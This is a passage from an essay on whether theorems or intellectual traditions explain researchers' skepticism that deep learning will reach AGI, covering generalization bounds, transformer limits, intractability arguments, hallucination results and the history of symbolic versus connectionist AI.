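Large networks raise a different worry, which is that they may fit the training examples and fail on new ones. Learning theorists call this overfitting, and they have proved bounds on how bad it can be. Suppose that training chooses one of N possible models using m independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the N models satisfies

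gap ≤ √[(ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

The gap is the difference between a model's error rate on the training examples and its error rate on new examples from the same source. The bound grows with N because having more models to choose from makes it more likely that one fits the training examples by luck.

A network with a million weights of 32 bits each can be in any of 2^32,000,000 states, so ln N is about 22 million. With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 15, which is useless because a difference between two error rates cannot exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion images.

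The bound doesn't guarantee that such a network will avoid overfitting, which is weaker than predicting that it will overfit. Still, it was natural for theorists to treat the lack of a guarantee as a warning, and Belkin's memory of what he and his colleagues believed around 2010 suggests that some did.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, gives strong evidence that training is not limited to a small and simple set of models. Such a limit could rescue the classical account by making the effective N much lower. Zhang and colleagues replaced all the labels in CIFAR10, a standard set of images in ten classes, with random ones, which left no relationship between images and labels to learn. Networks trained with the same settings as for the true labels quickly learned to reproduce the random labels perfectly. Their error rate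 on new images was 90%, the same as for guessing.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if training could reach only simple models, it should have failed to fit the random labels. Yet the same kind of network generalizes well when the labels are real. The set of possible models is the same in both cases, so its size cannot explain why only one network generalizes. Rademacher complexity, a more refined measure, has the same problem. It describes how well a set of models can fit random labels, and *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) concludes that in most cases it doesn't capture the abilities of deep networks. The experiments also showed that regularization, the use of techniques meant to prevent overfitting, can help but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization.

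The random-label experiment showed that the classical bounds could not distinguish a network that generalizes from one that memorizes. The bounds therefore give no reason to doubt deep learning, although the experiment didn't refute any theorem. It also weakens the argument that training is hard in practice, because ordinary methods quickly found suitable weights even for labels with no pattern.

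A skeptic can still object that both the bound and the experiment concern new examples from the same source as the training data. AGI would have to handle situations unlike those in its training data, and even a complete theory of performance on familiar kinds of data would not show whether deep learning can do that.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

Large language models use a design called the transformer, in which a fixed number of layers process all the words of a text in parallel. This makes training fast, but it limits how many steps of a calculation the model can do in sequence before it produces its next word.

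William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have made this limit precise. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), they showed that first-order logic with majority quantifiers can express anything a log-precision transformer can compute. Its formulas can state conditions on every position in a text, on some position, or on more than half of the positions. Log precision means that the number of bits used for each value grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can also compute anything such a transformer computes in one pass, if each gate works like a simple perceptron and the number of gates is polynomial in the length of the text.

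Such circuits can multiply long numbers, but they probably can't follow a long chain of changes. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a text lists a series of swaps. Finding the ball seems to require working through the swaps, so no fixed number of layers should be enough for lists of every length. This depends on a conjecture about circuits, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

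The limit also implies little about lists of ordinary length. Combining the swaps in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, takes 10 rounds for a thousand swaps and 20 for a million. A network with a few dozen layers might therefore handle any list a person would write.

Intermediate steps remove the limit. If a model writes down where the ball is after each swap and reads this back, each pass handles only one swap. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that the gain in power depends on the number of steps. If that number is polynomial in the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those a computer can solve in polynomial time. P contains most of the problems people use computers to solve in practice.

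The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Small errors can also accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it has only a 37% chance of completing a thousand steps without one. These are reasons to test models on long problems, but they don't prove that models must fail. Current systems routinely write out intermediate steps, so someone who knows only the limit on a single pass will be too skeptical about them.

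### Whether learning human-like intelligence is intractable

The limits above apply to particular networks or training problems. But in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that no method of learning from data can feasibly produce human-like intelligence. The team includes complexity theorists as well as cognitive scientists, so some theorists do give a theorem as their reason for doubt.

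Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She wants a program, no longer than some limit K, that behaves like a person in new situations. They call this problem AI-by-Learning.

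They set a very low standard for success. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviors are human-like in some situation, a program that chooses at random succeeds 1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program only has to beat chance by a small margin, and her method only needs a small probability of finding such a program. The margin and the probability can both shrink as the situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/n^d, where n is the number of bits in the description of a situation and d is a constant.

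The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives samples of n-bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1, and must determine which of two cases holds, given a guarantee that one of them does. Either an efficient program of at most a given size predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

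Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction. Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed. One could feed it samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behavior, and test the resulting program on fresh samples. One would repeat this many times and check whether the best program clearly beat 50% accuracy. The method should find a program that beats chance if a perfect one exists, and it cannot find one if no program beats chance. It would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's theorem.

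The testing itself requires little data. For example, 40,000 fresh samples are enough to distinguish an accuracy of 51% from 50%, because the standard error is then a quarter of a percentage point.

From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that learning would take an astronomical amount of time and data in situations as complex as those people face. They consider any system built in the next few decades a "decoy" and say rigorous tests will show that it differs greatly from people. They extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They also reject building the abilities separately, because if that were possible, combining them would have to be intractable.

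Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that D changes meaning during the proof, from a distribution of human behavior to, in the step that uses Perfect-vs-Chance, any distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time. A method that learns human behavior might fail on those other distributions, in which case it would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction. The appendix to the original paper avoids this problem by requiring the method to work "regardless of the distribution", but then the theorem only shows that no fast method can learn everything, which was already well known.

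To support the objection, he points out that the proof doesn't depend on any property of human behavior, so one could replace human behavior with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks have done it. It would also show that learning to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than average gray is intractable, although this is trivially easy.

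Guerzhoy also considers ways to repair the proof. One is to argue that human behavior is almost arbitrary, so the distinction hardly matters. He replies that human behavior is highly structured. A distribution of human chess moves, for example, has to reflect the rules of chess. Another is to require that a computer can sample from the distribution efficiently. This doesn't help much, because it still allows cases in which the "behavior" is a cryptographic scrambling of the situation, and nobody has shown that people naturally produce such data.

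Another approach would start from people's ability to carry out algorithms, some of which may be impossible to learn from inputs and outputs alone. But people usually need pen and paper for long calculations. Including what they write down in the data may make the learning problem easier, while leaving it out may make the problem unnatural, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key.

A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some patterns over others. No method is best for every possible problem, but networks designed for images learn natural images well because their biases suit such images. Guerzhoy knows of no proof that biases suited to general intelligence can't exist, though perhaps no one will ever find them.

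His objection defeats the proof as published. The wider conclusion is also doubtful because the standard for success is so low. Language models choose the next word of a human text from tens of thousands of options and do far better than chance. If the theorem applied to human language, and not just to arbitrary data, even this should be infeasible for texts of realistic complexity. A defender could reply that predicting text is only a small part of human behavior, or that the models' advantage over chance will vanish as situations become more complex, but the proof doesn't establish either claim.

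Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that success on today's tasks does not guarantee success on harder ones.

Both sides have since kept their positions. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, lists his reply as published in the journal that printed the original paper. He also argues from evolution that, because physical processes on Earth produced beings with human-level language, if producing them is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place. Van Rooij and Guest repeated the intractability claim in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article for psychologists.

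The argument from evolution also has a gap. Intractability describes how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, but evolution produced brains of limited size over billions of years. For the same reason, even a repaired intractability theorem would not by itself show that a system of human size is infeasible to build.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves that, for a finite set of tasks, a system's lowest average score across all possible weightings equals its score on its worst task, because one weighting puts all the weight on that task. A system can therefore have high general competence under a weighting that reflects human life and none under another, so a claim about whether it is AGI has to specify the tasks and their weights.

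### Why language models state falsehoods

Language models sometimes produce confident false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that part of the problem is statistical. Suppose a model's training data contain many mentions of birthdays, and 20% of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. A standard estimate then implies that about 20% of the birthday mentions in new text from the same source will be of birthdays missing from the training data.

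A calibrated model assigns probabilities that match the frequencies in the text, so it must produce unfamiliar birthdays about 20% of the time. Nearly all of these birthdays will be wrong, because the model has no basis for choosing among 365 days.

The proof depends on a special definition of a fact. *Innovation* (2026) explains that Kalai and Vempala's framework has no notion of truth beyond the source of the documents. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is a correct new scientific discovery.

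In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues extended the analysis to models that respond to prompts and showed that the usual training objectives would lead to errors even if the training data contained none. A model that reliably produced valid answers could also be used to tell valid answers from invalid ones, by checking which answers it assigns high probability. If the data give no way to make that distinction, the model must therefore make errors. This reasoning does not depend on transformers or next-word prediction, and it also covers models that write out reasoning steps or search for information.

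But a model can avoid false statements by answering "I don't know", though its output will then no longer match the frequencies in its training text. Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucination partly on tests that give credit for a lucky guess and none for admitting uncertainty.

This result gives little reason to doubt AGI, because a person forced to guess a stranger's birthday would usually get it wrong too. It gives more support to verification researchers who doubt that a language model can guarantee correct answers without an external check.

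### Theorems that favor learning machines

Other theorems seem to support deep learning. The best known are the universal approximation theorems, which show that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired if it has enough hidden units.

The reason is easy to see with one input. The output of a hidden unit with a large weight rises steeply from 0 to 1 at a chosen point. Adding many of these steps, each with its own height, produces a staircase that can follow any continuous curve. If the input runs from 0 to 1 and the curve's slope is never steeper than 1, about 50 steps keep the error within 0.01.

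The theorems allow the number of units to be impractically large. With ten inputs, the same construction would divide the space into 50^10 boxes, or nearly 10^17. Other constructions need far fewer units for functions with a convenient structure, but nobody knows whether human abilities have that structure. The theorems also don't show that training will find the right weights, or how many examples it would need. A lookup table with enough entries can also approximate any such function, but no one considers lookup tables a route to AGI.

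Ray Solomonoff's theory of universal induction, which dates from the 1960s, is about learning itself. His ideal predictor considers every program that could have produced the data so far. It gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), which favors short programs, and predicts the next item by a weighted vote. For a sequence of 0s and 1s,

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

Here the error is the difference between the predicted and true probability of the next item, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. If K is 1,000, the expected total of the squared errors is at most about 347, however long the sequence. On average, at most about 35,000 predictions are off by more than 0.1, even in a sequence of a trillion items.

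Marcus Hutter extended this idea to an agent called AIXI, which weights every computable environment in a similar way and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI defines general intelligence mathematically, but no one could build it.

No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor exactly, because no algorithm can determine in general which programs will ever produce an output. In *Is the theory of Deep Learning relevant to applications?* (2020), a panel discussion at the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), the physicist Max Tegmark called Solomonoff's measure of complexity NP-hard to compute, but it is uncomputable, which is worse. The predictor's weights also depend on the programming language, and the guarantee assumes that a computable process generated the data.

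Universal induction shows that learning to predict is not limited in principle to shallow patterns, since an ideal learner would eventually predict any computable source well. But nobody has shown that training a neural network comes close enough to this ideal, so the theory doesn't establish that deep learning will produce AGI.

### How much the theorems should change a person's mind

A theorem that ruled out AGI through deep learning would need a precise definition of AGI and a description of the tasks and data that people actually deal with. It would also have to cover the ways engineers can change the system, such as enlarging the network, adding intermediate steps or connecting it to other software. None of these results does all of that. The theorems that favor learning machines don't prove that AGI will arrive, either.

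In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy tried to restate well-known skeptical arguments about language models as claims in the theory of computation. He found that many of them are about learnability, meaning that suitable weights may exist but training on a feasible amount of data won't produce them. LeCun, for example, argues that human-level intelligence needs a model of how the world works. A large enough network could probably represent one, so the dispute is about whether it could learn one from text alone.

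Other arguments apply a limit proved for a simpler system to deep learning. An n-gram model, which predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words, cannot add two integers of arbitrary length. This theorem doesn't apply to language models, which some critics compare to n-gram models only by analogy. Similarly, the XOR result is true of perceptrons but not of networks with hidden layers.

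Current theory is of little help with learnability. At the CBMM panel, the learning theorist Lorenzo Rosasco recalled that about 15 years earlier, theory had been precise enough to guide algorithm design because practitioners used methods that theorists could analyze. He was not sure that theories of deep learning were useful for deep learning. Tomaso Poggio, another theorist on the panel, expected a good theory soon. He compared the situation to electricity. Maxwell's theory came about 60 years after Volta's battery of 1800, and engineers built telegraphs and motors in the meantime. On this view, the lack of a theory is not itself evidence that a technology is near its limits.

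These results should make people more skeptical if they think universal approximation means a network can learn anything, and less skeptical if they think NP-completeness makes training hopeless. Taken together, the results give good reason to distrust one-pass answers to long problems, confident claims about rare facts, and promises about performance in situations unlike the training data. They give little reason to assign AGI a much lower probability than a well-informed practitioner would.

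Theorems may still explain some theorists' doubts, as they apparently did Belkin's. A survey could test this by asking skeptics which result they rely on and what they think it proves. If many theorists mentioned intractability or overfitting, knowledge of theorems would help explain their skepticism, but this would not show that the skepticism was justified.

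## Intellectual tradition as the explanation

If theorems do not justify theorists' doubts about deep learning, the schools that trained these researchers may explain their doubts. According to the tradition hypothesis, researchers' skepticism comes from the methods, problems and standards of success they learned early in their careers. On this view, abstract work does not itself make researchers skeptical, and theorists are more skeptical as a group only because they more often come from schools that distrust neural networks. If this is right, knowing whether a researcher proves theorems or builds systems does not help predict their skepticism once their school is known.

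The hypothesis also applies to people who believe deep learning will reach general intelligence. If training explains why a logician doubts neural networks, it may also explain why someone who learned to build them trusts them.

### Two schools of machine intelligence

Neural networks are older than the term "artificial intelligence". *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) traces them to 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a model neuron with weighted inputs and a threshold. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, built the Mark I perceptron, a learning machine based on this principle. It had 400 light-sensitive cells, and electric motors adjusted its weights.

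John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1956 for the rival symbolic approach. McCarthy later said he chose the name partly to avoid association with cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and animals, which had produced the first neural networks.

The symbolic researchers were optimists about machine intelligence. Herbert Simon announced that he and Allen Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas, referring to their program, the Logic Theorist. Encouraged by such promises, American military funders expected machines that would translate Russian, infiltrate enemy lines and obey pilots' spoken commands. They cut their support when the programs turned out to work only in simplified, artificial settings. Rosenblatt's side also exaggerated. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that in about a year the perceptron would be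 able to recognize its surroundings without human training.

The early symbolic school doubted neural networks but was optimistic about achieving general intelligence. If its successors inherited that attitude, researchers' training should be a better predictor of doubt that scaling is sufficient than of long timelines. The lack of a link between preferred approach and forecast in Müller and Bostrom's survey is therefore only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

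### How the perceptron dispute closed and reopened

In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved that single-layer networks cannot compute exclusive-or and need to be very large for some other tasks. Many readers concluded that neural networks in general were a dead end. For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) interviewed researchers and funders to find out how that conclusion took hold. He borrows two concepts from the sociology of science, interpretative flexibility (people can read the same result in different ways) and closure (a field settles on one reading and stops taking the others seriously).

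The perceptron results left plenty of room for interpretation, because Minsky and Papert offered only an intuitive judgment about networks with more layers. David Block, an ally of Rosenblatt, objected in 1970 that no enthusiast would consider the single-layer version a typical perceptron. He thought the abilities of larger ones were mostly unexplored.

Block's reply had little effect, which Olazaran attributes largely to the strength symbolic AI had gained by then. According to Cardon and colleagues, a small group at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI funding that the Air Force and ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, granted between 1964 and 1974. Rosenblatt relied on the Office of Naval Research. Marvin Denicoff, who worked there, told Olazaran that it could offer $40,000 or $50,000 when ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. He also recalled that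 Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before *Perceptrons* appeared.

Other groups were already leaving the field. A team at Stanford that had built neural networks turned to signal processing, and one at the Stanford Research Institute took up symbolic AI and robotics. Rosenblatt continued almost alone until his death in 1971, working on a perceptron that he hoped would see, hear and speak. In 1976 Newell and Simon cited the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for their symbolic theory of intelligence, but competitors were absent partly because the symbolic school had won.

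The dispute reopened in the 1980s, when researchers began to train networks with hidden layers successfully. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the official story, in which the proofs had shown that further progress was impossible, resulted from symbolic AI becoming the established approach. The revival led researchers to rewrite that history.

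This is good evidence that people from different schools can draw different conclusions from the same theorem, but weaker evidence that school mattered more than technical results. Olazaran treats one side's technical superiority as a consequence of how the dispute was settled, never as a cause, so his approach rules out in advance that better evidence decided it. Technical progress clearly had some influence, since researchers in the 1960s did not know how to train networks with several layers, and interest returned after that problem was solved.

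The same experimental result can support either side. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, describes a network with hidden units that learned exclusive-or after 2,232 repetitions of a training cycle. A believer could point out that a single layer cannot learn this function, while a doubter could object that the network took so long to learn a function with only four possible inputs. Papert preferred to ask which tasks such a machine would learn quickly and which slowly. He complained that AI researchers wanted a verdict on neural networks as a whole and had therefore overlooked the favorable results that filled more than half of *Perceptrons*.

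### What the citation maps show

Cardon and colleagues looked for the two schools in the scientific literature. They collected 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence" from the Web of Science database and identified the 100 authors these publications cited most. They then linked authors whom the same publications regularly cited. An algorithm that looks for densely connected groups divided the network into two communities. Minsky, McCarthy, Simon and Newell are in one, and LeCun, Rumelhart and Hinton, all leading figures in neural networks, are in the other.

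To follow the schools over time, they used keywords to collect 65,522 symbolic publications and 106,278 connectionist ones. They compared how often other researchers cited each set between 1935 and 2005, adjusting for the growth of the database. The connectionist set was cited more in the early years of cybernetics. The symbolic set overtook it in the 1960s and led until the early 1990s, and the connectionist set regained the lead in the mid-1990s.

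The hypothesis requires that two distinct schools exist. The maps support this assumption but do not show what the members of each school believe. Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, two philosophers known for attacking symbolic AI, are in the symbolic community because people who write about symbolic AI cite them. Vladimir Vapnik, a learning theorist who helped invent support vector machines, is in the connectionist community, although many supporters of his method dismissed neural networks.

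The keywords also affect the result. The symbolic list includes "theorem prover" and "logic programming", so a verification paper that uses proof software counts as symbolic AI even if its author has no opinion about AI. Anyone who used these categories to classify researchers would assume part of the link between formal work and the symbolic school.

### What each school accepts as understanding

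Schools may also differ in what they count as success. At a 2011 MIT symposium, the linguist Noam Chomsky criticized statistical work on language for a notion of success that he considered new in science, one that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". Peter Norvig, who has worked on statistical language models at Google, replied in the essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He takes Chomsky to mean that describing the facts of language accurately is like collecting butterflies, and that a science should discover the principles that explain those facts.

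Norvig illustrates the difference with the justices of the US Supreme Court, who all shake hands with one another when they meet. If n justices attend, there are n(n − 1)/2 handshakes. A table could list the same numbers, from 0 handshakes for one justice to 36 for nine. The table and the formula agree in every case possible today, but only the formula shows why the numbers are what they are or gives the answer (45) if Congress adds a tenth justice.

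A second example supports the statistical side. Norvig tested the spelling rule "i before e except after c" on a trillion words of text. "I before e" alone was right about 79% of the time. Adding "except after c" reduced this to 75%, because words such as "science" and "species" are more common than words such as "receive". A simple rule can therefore be less accurate than a table of counts, although Norvig admits that a larger table of letter sequences would offer no concise insight into spelling.

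Norvig generally holds that success in engineering is evidence, but not proof, that a model is scientifically right. People can learn about a model with billions of parameters by studying where it succeeds and fails, even though they cannot interpret each parameter individually. He also considers probability essential to any theory of how people interpret speech, since a listener must guess the most likely meaning of a noisy signal. Norvig is summarizing an opponent's views, and Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science*, which largely agrees with him, notes some testiness in his reply.

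These standards help explain why the schools react differently to the same test score. A person who wants principles can see an excellent score and learn nothing they consider important. But Chomsky's complaint is about science, and a machine that nobody understands might still do all human work. His complaint leads to doubt about AGI only if one also believes that a system without explicit principles will fail in unfamiliar cases, as the handshake table does with ten justices. People from any school can test that belief, because it is a prediction about performance.

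The disagreement also exists within disciplines. Norvig cites the statistician Leo Breiman, who estimated in 2001 that 98% of statisticians tried to describe nature with a fairly simple model. The other 2% accepted complicated algorithms that predicted well, whether or not they resembled the process that produced the data. A doctorate in statistics would therefore show little about which standard a person had learned, so a survey would have to ask about methods as well as degrees.

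### A test that separates school from abstraction

If intellectual tradition explains the skepticism, abstract researchers from the connectionist or statistical school should be less skeptical than applied researchers from the symbolic school. We would expect the opposite if abstract work itself caused skepticism. This is the hypothesis's most distinctive prediction, but both kinds of researcher are uncommon.

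Let b be the percentage of skeptics among applied connectionists. Suppose that symbolic training adds t percentage points to this figure and abstract work adds a:

| | Symbolic school | Connectionist or statistical school |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | b + t + a | b + a |
| Applied | b + t | b |

The percentage of skeptics among applied symbolic researchers minus the percentage among abstract connectionists is t − a. If the result is positive, school matters more than abstraction, but abstraction may still have an effect. For example, if b is 40, t is 30 and a is 10, 70% of applied symbolic researchers are skeptical and 50% of abstract connectionists are, even though abstraction adds 10 points. Under the strict hypothesis, a is zero. Testing that requires comparing abstract and applied researchers within each school. All four groups are needed anyway, because abstract work might increase doubt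 in one school and reduce it in the other.

The main comparison would need only a few dozen people if the effect were large. If 80% of applied symbolic researchers and 40% of abstract connectionists were skeptical, a random sample of about 20 people from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

No survey in the earlier sections reports results for these four groups. The doubts of computational linguists and the AAAI respondents' support for symbolic methods broadly fit the hypothesis, but the published results don't show which school trained the respondents.

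### Documented cases

Without such a survey, the best available evidence is what individual researchers have said and done. This table sorts some of them by how they worked and by the school of thought they trained or first worked in, as far as either is known.

| | Symbolic school | Connectionist or statistical school |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Chomsky (fits); Minsky and Papert (hard to classify) | Poggio (fits); Belkin and supporters of support vector machines (do not fit) |
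| Applied | Kohlhase (partly fits); Norvig (does not fit) | Hinton (fits); LeCun (partly fits) |

Chomsky fits this account because he works with formal grammars and rejects statistical models as explanations. Poggio fits it because he didn't treat the lack of a theory as a sign of deep learning's limits. Geoffrey Hinton, who spent decades building neural networks, calls it a huge mistake to think that thoughts are symbolic expressions. Kohlhase builds symbolic systems, but he found the skeptical view increasingly hard to maintain. LeCun trusts neural networks in general but doubts that the current way of training them is enough.

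Training alone doesn't explain Minsky and Papert's criticism of neural networks, because neither came from a school that had taught him to distrust them. Papert recalls that both trained as mathematicians and worked on perceptrons for years before deciding to study the machines' limits together. They met at a conference where they happened to present overlapping papers on what such machines could do. Minsky had also built a neural network as a student in 1951.

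Norvig is a clearer exception. He spent about 14 years trying to make language models work with logical rules before he adopted probabilistic methods. He saw everyone around him make the same change, and nobody make the opposite one.

Researchers who favored support vector machines fit the hypothesis least well, because they came from statistical learning and their methods learned from data just as neural networks do. Yet a computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that nobody could publish a paper on neural networks at the time, and a French pioneer of deep learning recalled that these critics constantly objected that neural networks "aren't convex", meaning that training might not find the lowest possible loss. Both took part in the revival of neural networks and may exaggerate how badly others treated them. But the complaint itself is well documented, and because it is a demand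 for a mathematical guarantee, it fits the idea that theoretical orientation causes doubt better than the idea that symbolic training does.

A defender of the tradition hypothesis could plausibly reply that research on support vector machines was a school of its own, with convexity as its standard of success. But if any group of doubters can be labeled a school after the fact, no observation could contradict the hypothesis. A study would have to fix its list of schools before looking at anyone's opinions.

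Theoretical computer scientists, the first group named in the claim, also have no obvious place in the table. Many of them learned to analyze algorithms and belonged to neither school of AI. Scott Aaronson doubted in 2009 that human-level AI was near and later changed his mind, and the history of symbolic AI explains neither opinion. To cover people like him, the hypothesis needs an account of what their own field taught them about neural networks.

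Some applied researchers are just as hard to classify. In 2012 a neural network from Hinton's group won an image recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the second-best entry. One witness told Cardon and colleagues that the established vision researchers protested that this was impossible. He said they were not exactly logicians, but they wanted to be able to explain each step of their methods. By his account, engineers who competed on measured performance also commonly wanted explanations.

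These cases show that each combination of school and working style has produced people with different opinions, but they can't show how common any opinion is. In a group of 1,000 people, a writer looking for skeptics could find the same number of names to list whether 100 or 900 of them were skeptical. Well-known researchers are also more likely than others to have taken a side in public. People who fill in such a table usually know the researchers' opinions already, which can influence where they put a borderline person. Most of the opinions in this table are about a method, so they are not forecasts of AGI.

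### Choice, good reasons and careers

Even if a reliable survey found more skepticism in the symbolic school, it would not show that training caused it, because researchers choose their school. Suppose that 100 people train in each school and that training has no effect, so half of each group doubts that deep learning will reach general intelligence. Later, 40 of the 50 symbolic researchers who are not skeptical move to neural networks. The symbolic school then has 60 members, of whom 50 (83%) are skeptical, and the connectionist school has 140, of whom 50 (36%) are. A survey that grouped researchers by their current school would find a gap of almost 50 percentage points.

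Asking where people trained would avoid this error, but some students choose their training because of what they already believe. The most informative people would be those who had little choice, such as students whose university taught only one approach to AI when they arrived. If they later held the opinions typical of that approach, this would be much better evidence that training affects people's opinions.

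Members of a school may also have good reasons for their skepticism. In 2018 Gary Marcus, who wants to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, criticized deep learning as opaque, dependent on large amounts of labeled data, and poor at handling situations unlike its training data. The need for labels has since become less of a problem because language models learn mostly from raw text. There is still no general theoretical guarantee that deep learning will handle unfamiliar situations well. People with symbolic training may notice such weaknesses sooner because their school taught them to look for them. Tradition would then explain why they hold the belief, but the belief could still be true.

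The school's record is also a reason to discount confident claims that a task requires built-in rules. A French pioneer of deep learning told Cardon and colleagues that he had worked on speech, writing, text and social data, and that in each field learning from data had displaced systems built on human knowledge. Success in several separate fields does not establish that one system can master all of them, however, so general intelligence may not follow the same course.

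Career interest would produce much the same pattern as training. Researchers whose grants, students and reputation depend on symbolic methods have a reason to play down neural networks, just as neural network researchers have a reason to promote them. Papert admits that there was some hostility behind *Perceptrons* and that part of the motive was concern that funding and effort were going into misleading applications of neural networks. He insists that deeper intellectual concerns mattered more, but he could hardly be neutral about his own motives.

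To separate the effects of self-interest and training, a survey could look for people whose income and training would favor different views. An engineer who trained in symbolic AI but now works for a company that sells language models should doubt that deep learning will reach general intelligence if training matters more, and be confident that it will if self-interest does. Retired researchers would also be useful because they have the same training but no longer need grants, though they may still have reputations to protect.

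### Whether scientists resist new paradigms

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth succeeds mainly because its opponents eventually die. The tradition hypothesis would be more plausible if scientists in general never gave up the beliefs they learned in training. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin examined a related question in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) by comparing the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died at the height of their careers with similar fields that had not lost a leading figure.

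After the deaths, the scientists' former collaborators published less in the affected fields, while other researchers published about 8% more articles on average. These additional articles were unusually likely to be highly cited, and many came from people who had not worked in the field before. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders hesitate to challenge a field's leader while the leader is alive.

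The finding supports the idea that established leaders can slow the arrival of new approaches, which resembles what Olazaran describes in AI. But it concerns who publishes in a field, not what anyone believes. The number of articles by newcomers could have risen whether or not the scientists who stayed changed their minds. The life sciences also depend heavily on grants and journals that senior researchers help to control. In AI, companies paid for much of the recent work on neural networks, and public contests let outsiders show that their methods worked without first persuading the field's leaders.

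The history of AI doesn't fit Planck's remark well. Cardon and colleagues counted citations and found that neural networks overtook symbolic AI in the mid-1990s, when Minsky, McCarthy and Simon were all alive. Computational linguistics changed even faster. Norvig quotes the linguist Steve Abney, who wrote in 1996 that statistical methods had gone from virtually unknown to fundamental in ten years. That is too short a time for one generation to replace another, so either newcomers quickly outnumbered the older researchers or many older researchers changed methods in mid-career. Norvig himself changed because, he says, he and his colleagues had seen the limits of the old tools and the benefits of the new ones.

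## Exposure to scaling as the explanation

Norvig changed his methods after years of seeing what his tools could and could not do. The exposure hypothesis similarly holds that people who watch deep learning systems improve with scale come to expect more of them, and that theorists are more skeptical because they have seen less of that improvement.

If exposure to scaling explains differences in skepticism, people who work at the companies that train large models should be less skeptical than outsiders with the same education. Skeptics should also change their minds after they gain experience with strong systems.

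### Three kinds of exposure

Engineers who train large models see the effects of scaling most directly. They often train several small models first, fit a power law to the losses, and use it to predict the loss of a much larger model. If the larger model's loss matches the prediction, they have seen the effect of size with little else changing. They also see failed runs and the faults that colleagues correct before release.

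People with early access to an unreleased system see what it can do months before the public does. Sébastien Bubeck, who was known for proving theorems about learning and optimization, tested GPT-4 at Microsoft before its release. In March 2023, he and his colleagues described it as an early and incomplete form of AGI. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, and Bubeck joined OpenAI the following year.

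A few months of early access to a model can make a large difference. Henry Yuen, a quantum complexity theorist, has a favorite problem about a game in which two players, who cannot communicate but may share entangled quantum particles, answer a referee's questions. The problem is to determine how quickly their chance of winning n rounds at once shrinks as n grows, if they cannot win one round with certainty. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalls proving in 2016 that it shrinks at least as fast as a power of n, but he left open whether it shrinks exponentially. He tried the problem on GPT 5.5 in the summer of 2026, and the model made little progress. About a month later, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved it. Someone who knew only the released model would have had good reason to think AI could not yet solve the problem.

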